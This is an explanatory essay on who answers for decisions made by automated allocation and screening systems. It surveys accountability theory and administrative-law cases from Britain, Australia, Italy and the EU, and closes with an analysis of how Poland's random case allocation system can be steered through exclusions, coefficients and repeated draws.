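# Who answers for decisions delegated to automated allocation and screening systems

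## What does it mean for a person to answer for a decision made by software?

Courts, welfare agencies, employers and armed forces use software for two jobs that clerks and managers once did by hand. An allocation system decides who gets a piece of work or what level of service a person receives, such as which judge hears a claim or how many hours of home care a disabled person gets. A screening system flags people, cases or interests for exclusion, investigation or closer review, such as benefit claims for a fraud check. Many of these systems follow fixed rules written by people. Others use machine learning, in which the program derives its rule from past examples. With either kind, someone can lose a job, a benefit or a fair hearing because of the result, and may want to know whom to ask about it.

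In a hypothetical case, a tenant sues her landlord over a deposit. A clerk at the district court enters the claim into a program, which excludes the judges who are on leave, weights the others by their open cases, draws one at random and prints the name. The program uses no machine learning. Courts in Poland also assign cases by program. The tenant loses, and her lawyer then finds out that two of the five judges in the division were never in the draw, because someone had marked them absent while they were at work.

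"The computer picked the judge" is true and gets the tenant nowhere. Behind the printed name stand people in five different roles:

- The *authoriser* is the person or body who had the power to put the system into use for this kind of decision, and used it. Here that might be the court's president or a minister. An official who inherits a running system and keeps it running counts too, provided she could have stopped it.
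- The *rule-writer* fixes what the software does with its inputs: which judges are eligible, how heavily a long fraud trial weighs against a deposit claim. The role often splits between an official who settles the rule in words and a programmer who turns the words into code, and the two versions can differ. With machine learning, the rule-writer is whoever chooses the examples, the thing to predict and the score that triggers a flag.
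- The *data supplier* provides the facts on which the rule runs. The clerk who typed in the claim is one, and so is the secretary who marked two judges absent.
- The *user* acts on the result and gives it effect, like the registrar who sends the file to the judge on the printout. She may have no idea how the program works.
- The *corrector* had the power to change the result and a realistic chance of seeing that it was wrong. Both halves matter. A presiding judge who may reassign cases but never sees the absence list had only the power. A clerk who noticed the missing names but could not rerun the draw had only the chance.

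One person can hold several roles, a private supplier can hold some of them, and a role can be vacant. If nobody was in a position to correct an error, it could go unchecked, so that is worth finding out early. But the roles describe only how each party contributed to the result, not who must answer for it or to whom.

### What answering involves

Mark Bovens gives the most helpful definition here in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole agency, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office, or even a journalist.

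Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. The actor need not actually face consequences, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot impose consequences, and rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" partly for this reason, and partly because a forum may approve of an official's conduct.

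This narrow definition excludes much that is also called accountability. Publishing the program's code would make the district court more transparent and might help the tenant's lawyer, but it would not oblige anyone to answer her. Ministry instructions on how courts should record absences are a form of control in advance, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact. The program cannot be the accountable actor either, because software can print the steps it ran but has no obligations and cannot face consequences. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, accordingly treat automation as a kind of delegation, in which a human who can be accountable hands part of a task to a machine that cannot.

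Answering for a result is different from causing it. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) uses "responsibility" to mean having contributed to an outcome and "accountability" to mean having to answer for it or face sanctions. He argues that the two should match, but in practice they often don't. The secretary caused the false absences, but the court's president, who caused nothing directly, may still have to explain to a judicial council why nobody compares the absence list with the duty roster.

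Legal liability is narrower than accountability. A court asks whether someone broke a legal standard and owes damages or a penalty. Bovens treats courts as one type of forum, alongside political, administrative, professional and social ones. A minister can lose office without having broken any law, and a state can pay compensation without any official explaining what happened. Blame is also distinct, because a forum can hear a full account and find that nobody was at fault.

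A good record of a decision is no substitute for a person who answers for it either. Heilbrunn's unrefereed discussion paper, *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (2026), distinguishes auditability, the capacity to reconstruct how a decision was made, from accountability, which requires someone who can justify it. That distinction seems right. Heilbrunn also claims that the better organisations become at tracing decisions, the harder it gets to find anyone who will answer for them. He offers illustrations but no data for this claim, and the opposite can happen, since a log that names the secretary makes her and her supervisor easier to find.

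### Many hands

The most familiar obstacle is the problem of many hands, which Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Heilbrunn's example of a recruitment system illustrates the problem. A data scientist designed the model, personnel specialists selected the variables, an outside firm supplied the infrastructure, a recruiter interpreted the recommendation, a manager approved the decision and a compliance officer checked the procedure. Each can explain part of the process to a rejected applicant who wants an explanation of the whole decision.

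Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with this problem. It can treat the organisation as the actor, which avoids the search for individuals. It can call the person at the top to account and let her deal with her subordinates afterwards. It can hold any member answerable for everything, which is quick but mostly unjust. In the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the director who ordered secret accounts was not in the same position as a statistician processing data. Finally, the forum can weigh what each person did. Bovens finds this last approach the most morally adequate, but it also takes the most work, because somebody has to establish who did what.

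It matters whether nobody is responsible for a decision or several people are, each for something different. Braham and van Hees call the first a responsibility void and the second fragmentation. The tenant's case is fragmented. The secretary made a false entry, and the rule-writer built a program that accepts an absence without a reason or an end date. Both were at fault, though neither would recognise their fault as "the unfair draw".

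Thompson thinks investigators give up too soon on holding individuals responsible. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he examines the usual excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" cannot be a good defence, since everyone involved could use it and no one would be left responsible. Ignorance excuses only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and an executive need not have foreseen the particular slip, only that slips of that kind were likely. "I had no choice" generally means that the choices were few and unpleasant, so investigators should ask which ones were really open. He also recommends replacing broad descriptions of the outcome, such as "the system was unfair", for which no one can be held responsible, with narrow ones, such as "nobody checked the absence list in March", for which someone may well be.

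Thompson admits that after a major oil spill or a financial crisis, the combined faults of all the individuals look small beside the harm. He still thinks investigators should name people. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately avoided individual blame, and Thompson objects on practical grounds that anyone who wanted to redesign the offices that failed could not identify them from its report.

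### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines leave no one responsible, unlike cases of many hands, where there are responsible people to find. He says a person can fairly be held responsible for something only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. An ordinary machine's operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and so passes control to her. She is responsible as long as the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning in use, because it changes its own rules in response to its surroundings and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.

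One of Matthias's examples is a kind of allocation system. A group of lifts in an office tower learns the building's traffic patterns by trial and error, and one day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a meeting, and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer built a sound learning method and could not have foreseen this wait, and the operator only switched the lifts on. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible. He doesn't think giving up such machines is realistic, so he expects this gap in responsibility to grow.

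Matthias's full argument requires a machine that keeps learning while in use, so it does not cover the tenant's case. He says that every error in a conventional program is a programmer's error, which someone can find and fix, and that the programmer can rightly be held responsible for it. He is not much more worried about expert systems, because a person can read and correct their written rules. A rule-based draw of judges is therefore outside his thesis. If anything, he is too quick to hold the programmer responsible, since the programmer may have faithfully coded a ministry's bad rule. A learned model whose developers stop training it before use is a harder case because nobody can read its rule directly, but it stays the same while people test it.

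The usual argument for holding people responsible for a decision made by software is that they chose to deploy it. Loi and Spielkamp argue that delegating a task is still a human act. A contributor to the website AIhub makes the same point about software agents that delete data or bring down a service. Someone defined the agent's permissions and objective, and describing its behaviour as autonomous ends the inquiry before it reaches that person.

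This reply shows that somebody is responsible for the decision to deploy, but not that she is responsible for the half-hour wait if no reasonable person would have foreseen it. Matthias allows for this difference when he says that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. Peter Königs, whose position Champagne (2025) examines, accepts that such gaps exist but denies that they are a problem. His view has some merit for public decisions, at least if we distinguish accountability from blame. Matthias's condition of control must be met for blame to be fair, but a duty to explain requires less. A court president who introduces a learning system can owe an explanation of why she did so, what tests she requested and how she responded to complaints, even if nobody was at fault for the bad result.

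### The moral crumple zone

Forums sometimes hold the wrong person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame despite having had little control over the failure. She named the idea after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator's blame protects the reputation of the technology.

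Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. Management had also ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters, but the headlines were about human error.

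The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it, and they failed to recover from a stall. Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Under that standard, when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be found to have malfunctioned.

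Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, not about legal liability, and she does not think the human operator always gets the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its manufacturer. The technician could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on the accidents by the time the press reported them. Elish suggests that crumple zones form in the first days after a dramatic public failure. The idea should therefore be applied to offices with care, because a faulty draw of judges or a wrong benefit score tends to come to light slowly, more like the Therac-25 accidents than a plane crash. But the clerk at the counter may still be blamed, as the only part of the system that the tenant meets.

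### Imperfect delegation

Loi and Spielkamp treat several of these problems as departures from ideal delegation. In their account, delegation is ideal when the machine does what the person intended, she has a reasonable guarantee of this, and she understands how relying on the machine affects her own beliefs. She then keeps full responsibility for what it does. They think delegation is rarely ideal and name three ways it falls short: distributed responsibility, where others in the organisation shaped her reliance on the machine; induced acceptance, where someone else set its goals and refusing it would require too great a sacrifice from her; and acceptance through ignorance, where she does not understand what it does.

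Their main example combines them. A personnel officer in a public body rates applicants with software that scans CVs. Management presses her to use it for everything, she has little time, and her training was so poor that she doesn't know the software is unsuitable for the post she is filling. When a rejected candidate asks why, she truthfully replies that the rating looked like the fairest and most accurate method available to her. She has given her reasons, but they should not satisfy any reasonable listener. Accountability has failed even though somebody answered, and punishing her would not fix that. The candidate may well have no right to ask her manager or the firm that wrote the software the same question.

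Among the five roles, the user is answering for choices that belong to the authoriser and the rule-writer. This idea does not depend on machine learning, so it suits a field full of simple programs. Loi and Spielkamp read 16 guidelines on AI in the public sector and concluded that these, too, could be understood as about delegation in general.

They also make the stronger claim that something has gone wrong even if a supplier builds better principles into its software than the government asked for and everyone is better off. On the democratic theory they favour, the problem is that people whom the public cannot hold to account are now governing. A reader who cares only about outcomes will not be persuaded by this and must rely instead on evidence that accountability improves outcomes. They concede that, at least for public transparency, such evidence may be hard to find.

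### How much the software decides

The division of roles depends on how much the software decides. Under *full automation*, the result takes effect without anyone looking at the individual case. Under *recommendation with sign-off*, the software proposes a result, and a person must either approve it or override it with a different one. Under *allocation or screening that shapes who decides*, the software selects the decision-maker, or the cases that reach one, but that person decides the substance. Engineers draw finer distinctions; Elish cites a scale with ten levels.

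Under full automation there may be no user, so the authoriser and the rule-writer must do most of the explaining. Loi and Spielkamp distrust the label "full automation" because some human always controls the automation. They also point out that the label does not reliably indicate how much is at stake. A risk score that a criminal court merely consults may deserve more attention than a fully automatic translation of company news.

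Sign-off can mislead because it puts a name on the decision. In the opinion piece *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) describes an "oversight fallacy", in which officials attach accountability to the visible result although the choices that mattered were made earlier, about the objectives and the data. He is writing about adaptive systems, and his extended example, a city-management platform, is hypothetical, but the point also holds for the simplest program. A registrar who approves the printed name cannot see from it that two other names were missing. Whether reviewers catch the errors they could see is an empirical question, complicated by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

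The district court seems to belong to the remaining category. The program picked the judge who decided the tenant's claim, but picking the judge was also a decision, and it was fully automated. The degree of automation therefore depends on which decision one asks about. The judge can answer for the judgment in written reasons that a higher court may review, but he knows nothing about the draw that assigned him the case. Quite possibly, no forum has ever asked the court's president about it.

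## In law, who made the decision?

To bring the unfair draw before a higher court, the tenant's lawyer must identify a decision, not just a printout, and an office-holder whom the law treats as having made it. Legal systems usually identify that office-holder by attribution, a rule under which one person's act, or a program's output, counts as someone else's act. Attribution need not match what happened, so a minister can be the legal author of a letter she never saw. Countries differ over how much she must have known, or been able to check, before the letter counts as hers.

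### From the minister's officials to the minister's computer

When a British statute gives a power to a named office-holder, courts presume that she must exercise it herself unless the statute allows her to delegate it. A formal delegate decides in her own right, under a document that shows who gave her the power and what its limits are.

Government departments could not rely on such documents alone, and in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) the English Court of Appeal let officials decide for ministers without them. During the Second World War, a senior civil servant had requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company objected that nobody at the head of the ministry had considered its case. Lord Greene replied that ministers have far too many functions to perform them all in person. Under the Carltona principle, the official's decision is the minister's, so nobody has to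 prove a delegation. Lord Greene linked this to the minister's accountability to Parliament, which covers both what her officials do and any choice to give an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

The principle does not apply when a statute requires the minister to consider the matter personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a 1973 order detaining the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial was invalid because a junior minister had made it without the Secretary of State personally considering it.

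It is doubtful that Carltona extends to computer programs. Lord Greene's practical reason applies well, because neither a minister nor her staff can process a million benefit claims. His remark about junior officials also applies, because a minister who installs unsuitable software has entrusted the work badly. But he was describing responsible officials, who can refer unusual cases to a superior and answer questions about their decisions afterwards. It may be better to treat a program that follows fixed rules as a calculator, and the official who approved the rules as having decided every case in advance. This works tolerably where the rules leave nothing to judgement, but badly for a learned model, because its developers never set out the rule in words.

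In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions if one of her officers is responsible for its operation. *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, cites this provision and a Canadian immigration statute, and suggests that legislators feared automation would otherwise breach the rule against passing on a power without authority. It also questions how useful such provisions are, because the office-holder must still obey the rest of administrative law.

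### Australia's deeming provisions

Australian statutes go further and state whose decision the output is. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, a typical example, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and a decision made by such a program is taken to be the head's own. This deeming provision creates a legal fiction, which is useful because a claimant who loses a payment then has a decision to challenge and an office-holder to challenge over it.

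In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to an Australian Senate committee, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) report that primary legislation contained 46 provisions for decisions by computer as of 2024. Parliament had added them one at a time, many without safeguards. The three want any new provision to specify which decisions it covers, which officers are legally responsible and what protects the people affected.

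A deeming provision assigns a decision to the authoriser's office, regardless of who caused any error in it. If a clerk mistypes a claimant's income, the head of the department has still, in law, made the resulting decision. This is convenient for the claimant, who does not need to find the clerk, but the name on the decision may be of very little use in working out what went wrong.

### Pintarich and the missing mental process

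Without a deeming provision, an authority may be able to disown what its computer sent out. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich, in a deputy commissioner's name, offering to accept about A$839,000 by the end of January to settle his debt. The letter described this sum as including interest. An officer had entered details into a system that generated the letter from a template, and he did not read it before it went out. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest and that nobody had agreed to waive it.

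In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges of the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had never concluded that the interest should be waived, so there was no decision to bind the tax office.

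Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to change as agencies automated more of their decisions, some with no human mental input. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an authority could issue something that looked in every respect like a decision and later renounce it because of what an official had or had not been thinking, when the citizen had seen only the letter.

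The dissent's approach could occasionally cost public money when a template letter is sent in error. But the majority's rule puts that loss on the person least able to prevent the error, and it gives the agency a better excuse the less its staff look at what they send. The case is narrower than its reputation, because the software applied no test to Pintarich's debt and a human officer had been handling the file. It does not establish that a benefit claim processed entirely by a program can never produce a decision, and the question hardly arises under statutes with a deeming provision.

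A legislature can provide for a decision to exist in law without any mental process behind it. Under a new Australian rule for people with disabilities, if the agency fails to decide within 90 days on a request to reassess someone's support plan, the request counts as refused. The person can then seek a review of the refusal, even if nobody has considered the request.

### The Italian teachers

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, took a more demanding view of attribution in a group of judgments in 2019. The cases arose from a 2015 school reform, after which the education ministry hired and moved large numbers of teachers. An allocation system assigned each teacher a post based on the teachers' rankings, their stated preferences and the vacancies. The program followed written rules and used no machine learning. It sent some teachers to provinces far from home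 while lower-ranked colleagues got places those teachers had wanted, and the ministry could not give them an intelligible explanation.

In April 2019 the court ruled for a group of these teachers. It did not object to automation, which it thought well suited to large, standardised procedures that leave officials little to judge. But it held that the formula inside the program was still an administrative rule, written by people on behalf of a public authority, and had to meet the usual requirements of publicity, reasonableness and proportionality. The teachers and the court therefore had to be able to learn who wrote the rule, how they developed it, what data it used and what it prioritised, in language that a person without technical training could follow, so disclosing the source code was not enough. The court treated the impossibility of understanding how the posts had been assigned as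 enough in itself to invalidate the procedure.

Further judgments in December 2019 dealt with the same reform. The judges saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions either, but they set two minimum guarantees. The method and its criteria must be fully known in advance, and the decision must be attributable to the body that holds the legal power. That body must be able to verify that the program's choices are logical and lawful, and a human must be able to confirm or reject the result. The court reasoned that suppliers could not plead trade secrets, because a firm that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that goes with it.

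An Australian deeming provision attributes the decision to the office-holder by declaration. The Italian judges required that the competent authority be able to take responsibility for the decision, which in practice means being able to check it. In the terms used for the tenant's case, the authoriser must also be a potential corrector. The Italian rule seems better, and it requires more of public bodies than a signature. If a ministry buys a program it cannot explain, the decisions it makes with that program may be invalid.

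### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. In May 2023, Administrative Law Matters judged that the word "solely" left the article rather weak. An organisation could have software produce a score, have an employee act on it, and say that the employee had decided.

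The EU's Court of Justice closed much of that route in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency. SCHUFA uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, and sells the estimate to banks as a score. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general principles of the calculation, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision to refuse her.

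The court held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces the score, if the bank "draws strongly" on that score in choosing whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to explain it would fall on the bank, which did not know how the score worked, and not on the agency, which did.

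How heavily a user relies on a score remains a question of fact. A caseworker who often departs from it for her own reasons is probably still making the decision. The judgment also concerned a private credit agency, although Article 22 is not limited to private bodies. In February 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

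The United Kingdom, by contrast, has since loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts such decisions where they rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. Other solely automated decisions are broadly permitted if the safeguards in Article 22C are in place. According to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), these safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026. They entitle the person to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

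None of this covers a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if the software's recommendation heavily influenced it. Agencies therefore have an awkward incentive to add a reviewer, since doing so may relieve them of the duty to offer these safeguards. The dispute is then about whether the reviewer does anything useful. Article 22D also creates a deeming power, which lets the Secretary of State settle part of that dispute by declaring in regulations that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

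### A duty to ask about the tool

For the British decisions that fall outside Article 22C, Huq proposes an older remedy, drawn from the *Tameside* case, which the House of Lords decided in 1976. A newly elected council had dropped a plan to abolish its selective grammar schools and had to choose pupils for them within a few months, while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education thought this unworkable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan, but he lost the case. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question, which was whether it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a tolerable selection without them.

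Officials therefore have a duty to inquire. Huq argues that when software materially influences a decision, this duty should cover the tool as well as the facts of the case. An official who relies on a risk score should have some basis for thinking that the tool suits the task and that its scores are reliable. How much she must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the score.

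The obstacle is the standard of review. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court confirmed that how far to investigate is mainly the authority's decision. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Huq discusses the administrative lawyer Paul Craig, who questions whether such a lenient test is adequate for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where rights are at stake. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority depends on a recommendation, the more irrational it is for the authority to know nothing about where the recommendation came from.

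That argument is about what courts should do, but some decisions point in its direction on other legal grounds. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached a statutory equality duty by using facial recognition, a machine-learning tool, without taking reasonable steps to check whether it was biased by race or sex. In a Canadian case that Administrative Law Matters recounts, a tribunal stripped two women of refugee status after the government produced photo comparisons. The women objected that the comparisons probably came from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women. The tribunal declined to look into this, and in 2022 the Federal Court quashed its decision, mainly because the tribunal's reasons for declining were inadequate.

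Huq's proposal would be most useful against an authority that has made no inquiries. An authority with a supplier's brochure and one validation report on file would be much harder to challenge successfully under the *Tameside* standard, however poor the report. The duty also covers only what the authority ought to have known, so an official who inquired properly and was misled has done nothing unlawful.

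### Evaluative determinations

Australia has enacted one of the widest deeming provisions yet in a law reforming the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026. Parliament passed it on 19 August, according to *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026), from the NDIS Commission, the scheme's regulator. The disability news service abilityNEWS (2026) reports that it received assent the next day as Act No. 66 of 2026. Under the timetable in the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), published in July, the automation provisions took effect seven days after assent. The Senate amended the bill again before passing it, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary, *Final changes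 to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no change to automation.

The law allows the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to arrange for computer programs to make "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a requirement has been met. The law treats whatever a program does under such an arrangement as done by the chief executive for all purposes. Brennan and colleagues believe that no earlier Australian statute expressly authorised automating discretion.

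According to the memorandum, the chief executive must first publish a written instrument that works like a decision tree. It lists circumstances objective enough for a program to detect and fixes the outcome that must always follow from each. A case that fits none of them goes to a person. For example, a claim for a cheap, routine item of equipment could be approved automatically if the item is on an approved list, costs less than a set amount and matches the participant's plan. None of this requires machine learning. The program mainly applies a rule that the chief executive made by exercising discretion in advance, so it is fairly honest to attribute the decision to the chief executive, as far as the rule goes.

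Listing the circumstances does not resolve the concern that discretion exists for cases nobody foresaw, because a participant may fit them all and still have an unusual reason for a different outcome. Brennan and colleagues want this kind of automation confined, as a general rule, to decisions that clearly benefit the person. They also object that Parliament cannot veto the instrument, and that the minister can extend automation to almost any other provision of the scheme through secondary legislation, although Parliament can disallow that legislation.

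Only the chief executive may replace a program's decision, if satisfied that it is not the "correct or preferable" one, and cannot delegate that power. The drafters present this power as a key safeguard of human oversight. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck, with junior staff unable to correct errors they see and participants having to ask the chief executive, who has no obligation to consider their requests. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, a significant number of them with the help of computers.

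Participants keep whatever rights of review they would have had against a human decision. The scheme's law bars anyone involved in a decision from reviewing it internally. Because the chief executive is now deemed to have made every automated decision, a separate clause had to remove that restriction.

It can also be unclear which step counts as the decision. Brennan and colleagues describe how the government intends to treat the scheme's new assessments of support needs. An assessment would determine a person's budget but would count only as an input to the decision approving their plan. A tribunal could then order a new assessment but could not change the plan itself. SCHUFA made much the same argument about its scores, and the EU's judges rejected it. There has been a similar dispute over an Australian tool that sets funding levels in aged care.

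### A name in law and an answer in fact

Attributing a decision identifies the actor in Bovens's definition of accountability. *Pintarich* shows why this matters, because a taxpayer who cannot point to a decision has nothing to argue about. The definition also requires a forum and possible consequences, which attribution does not provide.

Challenges usually go to court, and Administrative Law Matters lists reasons why judicial review often disappoints. Judges work from the information that was before the decision-maker, which rarely includes how the software sorted the files or whether that sorting influenced the official's view of them. Screening is especially hard to challenge. If a program leads a regulator to open a file on someone, her rights are not yet affected, and the regulator owes her no duty of fairness until it takes steps towards a penalty. Remedies can also be inadequate.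 When an algorithm adjusted British school-leavers' exam grades in 2020, a court could at most have declared the grading unlawful, which would not have got a student into university.

Before any of that, the person has to know that software was involved, and a law authorising automation does not ensure that they will. In October 2025 Australia's Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies that had statutory authority to automate decisions. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, only 17% disclosed that they used automated decision-making in the section where agencies must describe how they operate. Another 39% mentioned it there without confirming that they used it, and 43% did not mention it there. No agency had published a policy on the subject. It is unclear from these figures how many of the agencies that did not mention automation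 were using it, and that uncertainty is part of the problem.

The new disability law is better on this point. When a program takes an action that the agency would have had to notify a person about, the notice must now state that a program took it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) summarises an amendment that also requires the chief executive to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start. The agency's annual report must include information about cases in which the chief executive replaced a program's decision or was not satisfied with it. Parliament can then ask about these errors, provided the chief executive learns of them.

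A chief executive can be expected to explain the rule, the testing and the complaints procedure. To explain why a particular claim failed, however, they would need to find the staff who supplied the data and the records of what the program did with it. Attributing the decision to the chief executive in law does not ensure that those staff can be identified or that those records are kept. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires agencies and many companies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that programs make or substantially inform. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) advises organisations to prepare an internal inventory that records each system's "accountable owner", but the published policy need not include that name.

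## When software assigns cases to judges, who can still steer them?

Courts assign judges by lot so that nobody can choose a judge for her likely ruling. Two judges may read the same contract or police file differently, and a minister or rich litigant who could pick between them would not need to bribe or threaten either. Societies have long chosen jurors and judges by lot for this reason. In the tenant's case, the court drew lots, but two of the five judges had no chance of getting her claim.

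European standards allow courts to assign cases without a lottery. *Minimum Judicial Standards IV* (2014), from the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ), lets a court's president assign cases personally, provided the choice follows objective criteria such as workload and specialist experience. The court should publish its method, record its reasons for any departure from it, and tell the parties who their judge is early enough for them to object. The president, a senior judge or a court board should be responsible for allocation even if a civil servant carries it out. The ENCJ decided not to set a standard for outside audits.

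The main argument for assigning cases by lottery is that criteria such as experience make it possible to favor a judge without anyone being able to prove it. But a pure lottery doesn't account for how busy each judge is or who is on holiday. Someone therefore has to enter this information into the court's program, and whoever does so has some influence over the result.

### From the list of judges to the draw report

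Poland's Law and Justice (PiS) government introduced the Random Case Allocation System (SLPS in Polish), which has assigned cases in the ordinary courts since January 2018. According to Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases*, people saw it as a way to counter the power of court presidents, whom the minister of justice appoints. But the minister's department developed the program, and the minister sets its rules by regulation. The program combines fixed rules with a random number generator and uses no machine learning.

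Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) reviews the ministry's description of the program. Together with the facts of a later court case, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. The program takes a list of judges who could receive the case.
2. It reads an allocation coefficient for each judge, which adjusts her share of new cases. A judge with other duties might have a lower one.
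3. It leaves out anyone who is unavailable. The description mentions a parameter called "HolidaysFrom" and a slider labelled "Exclude from the draw".
4. It draws a name from the judges who remain.
5. It produces a draw report, and the judge named there takes the case.
6. If she later has to give the case up, the court's college, an administrative body, can release her from it. The case then goes back into the draw.

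Only the fourth step is random. People set the list, the coefficients and the exclusions, and they decide whether to release a judge.

### Three judges out of ten

Suppose a division has ten judges with equal coefficients. Each has a 10% chance of getting the next case. If someone marks seven of them as unavailable, the other three have a 33% chance each. The draw is still random, and an engineer who tested only the number generator would find nothing wrong. But whoever marked the seven has limited the draw to three judges of her choosing. If she marks nine, she has picked the judge, and the program will still print a draw report.

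Seven absences may also be genuine, for example during a school holiday. The percentages are the same either way, so an investigator cannot tell from them whether anyone cheated. The investigator would have to know who entered each absence, when they entered it, and whether the judge was really away.

Changing a judge's coefficient is a weaker way to influence a single case. In a simple weighted draw, halving one judge's coefficient reduces her chance from 10% to about 5%, while everyone else's rises to between 10% and 11%. Over a thousand cases, she would get about 53 instead of 100. Someone could keep a troublesome judge away from most of the division's work this way, and it would look like a decision about workload.

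Another method is to repeat the draw. With three judges in the pool, a particular judge's name will come up at least once in five attempts about 87% of the time. With all ten in the pool, it will come up at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Anyone who can rerun the program and discard the earlier results therefore has nearly as much control as someone who can edit the list, provided they repeat the draw enough times.

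Releasing a judge after the draw is mainly useful for avoiding someone. If a court president wants to keep a case from one of ten judges, the draw will pick someone else nine times out of ten. If it picks that judge, the college can release her, and the next draw runs among the other nine. To get a favoured judge this way, the college would have to release several people in a row, which colleagues would probably notice, and make a formal decision each time. A false absence might leave no trace except a database entry, if the database keeps old entries.

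### Four years for the algorithm

In the first years of SLPS, people outside the ministry could check very little of this. Moje Państwo Foundation, a Polish organisation that campaigns for open government, began trying to get the algorithm in 2017, while the system was still being tested. In 2018 the Provincial Administrative Court in Warsaw held that the algorithm was not public information. Mazur points out in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* that citizens, judges and members of parliament could not see the algorithm.

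The Supreme Administrative Court reversed that ruling in 2021. It observed that the minister's regulation set out the principles the program should follow but did not explain how the program worked. The court reasoned that the steps for assigning a case to a judge are information about how a public authority acts, even when a computer carries them out. Its ruling covered the algorithm, meaning a description of those steps in words or diagrams. The court did not decide whether the public may also see the source code, the text of the program, because that was not part of the case.

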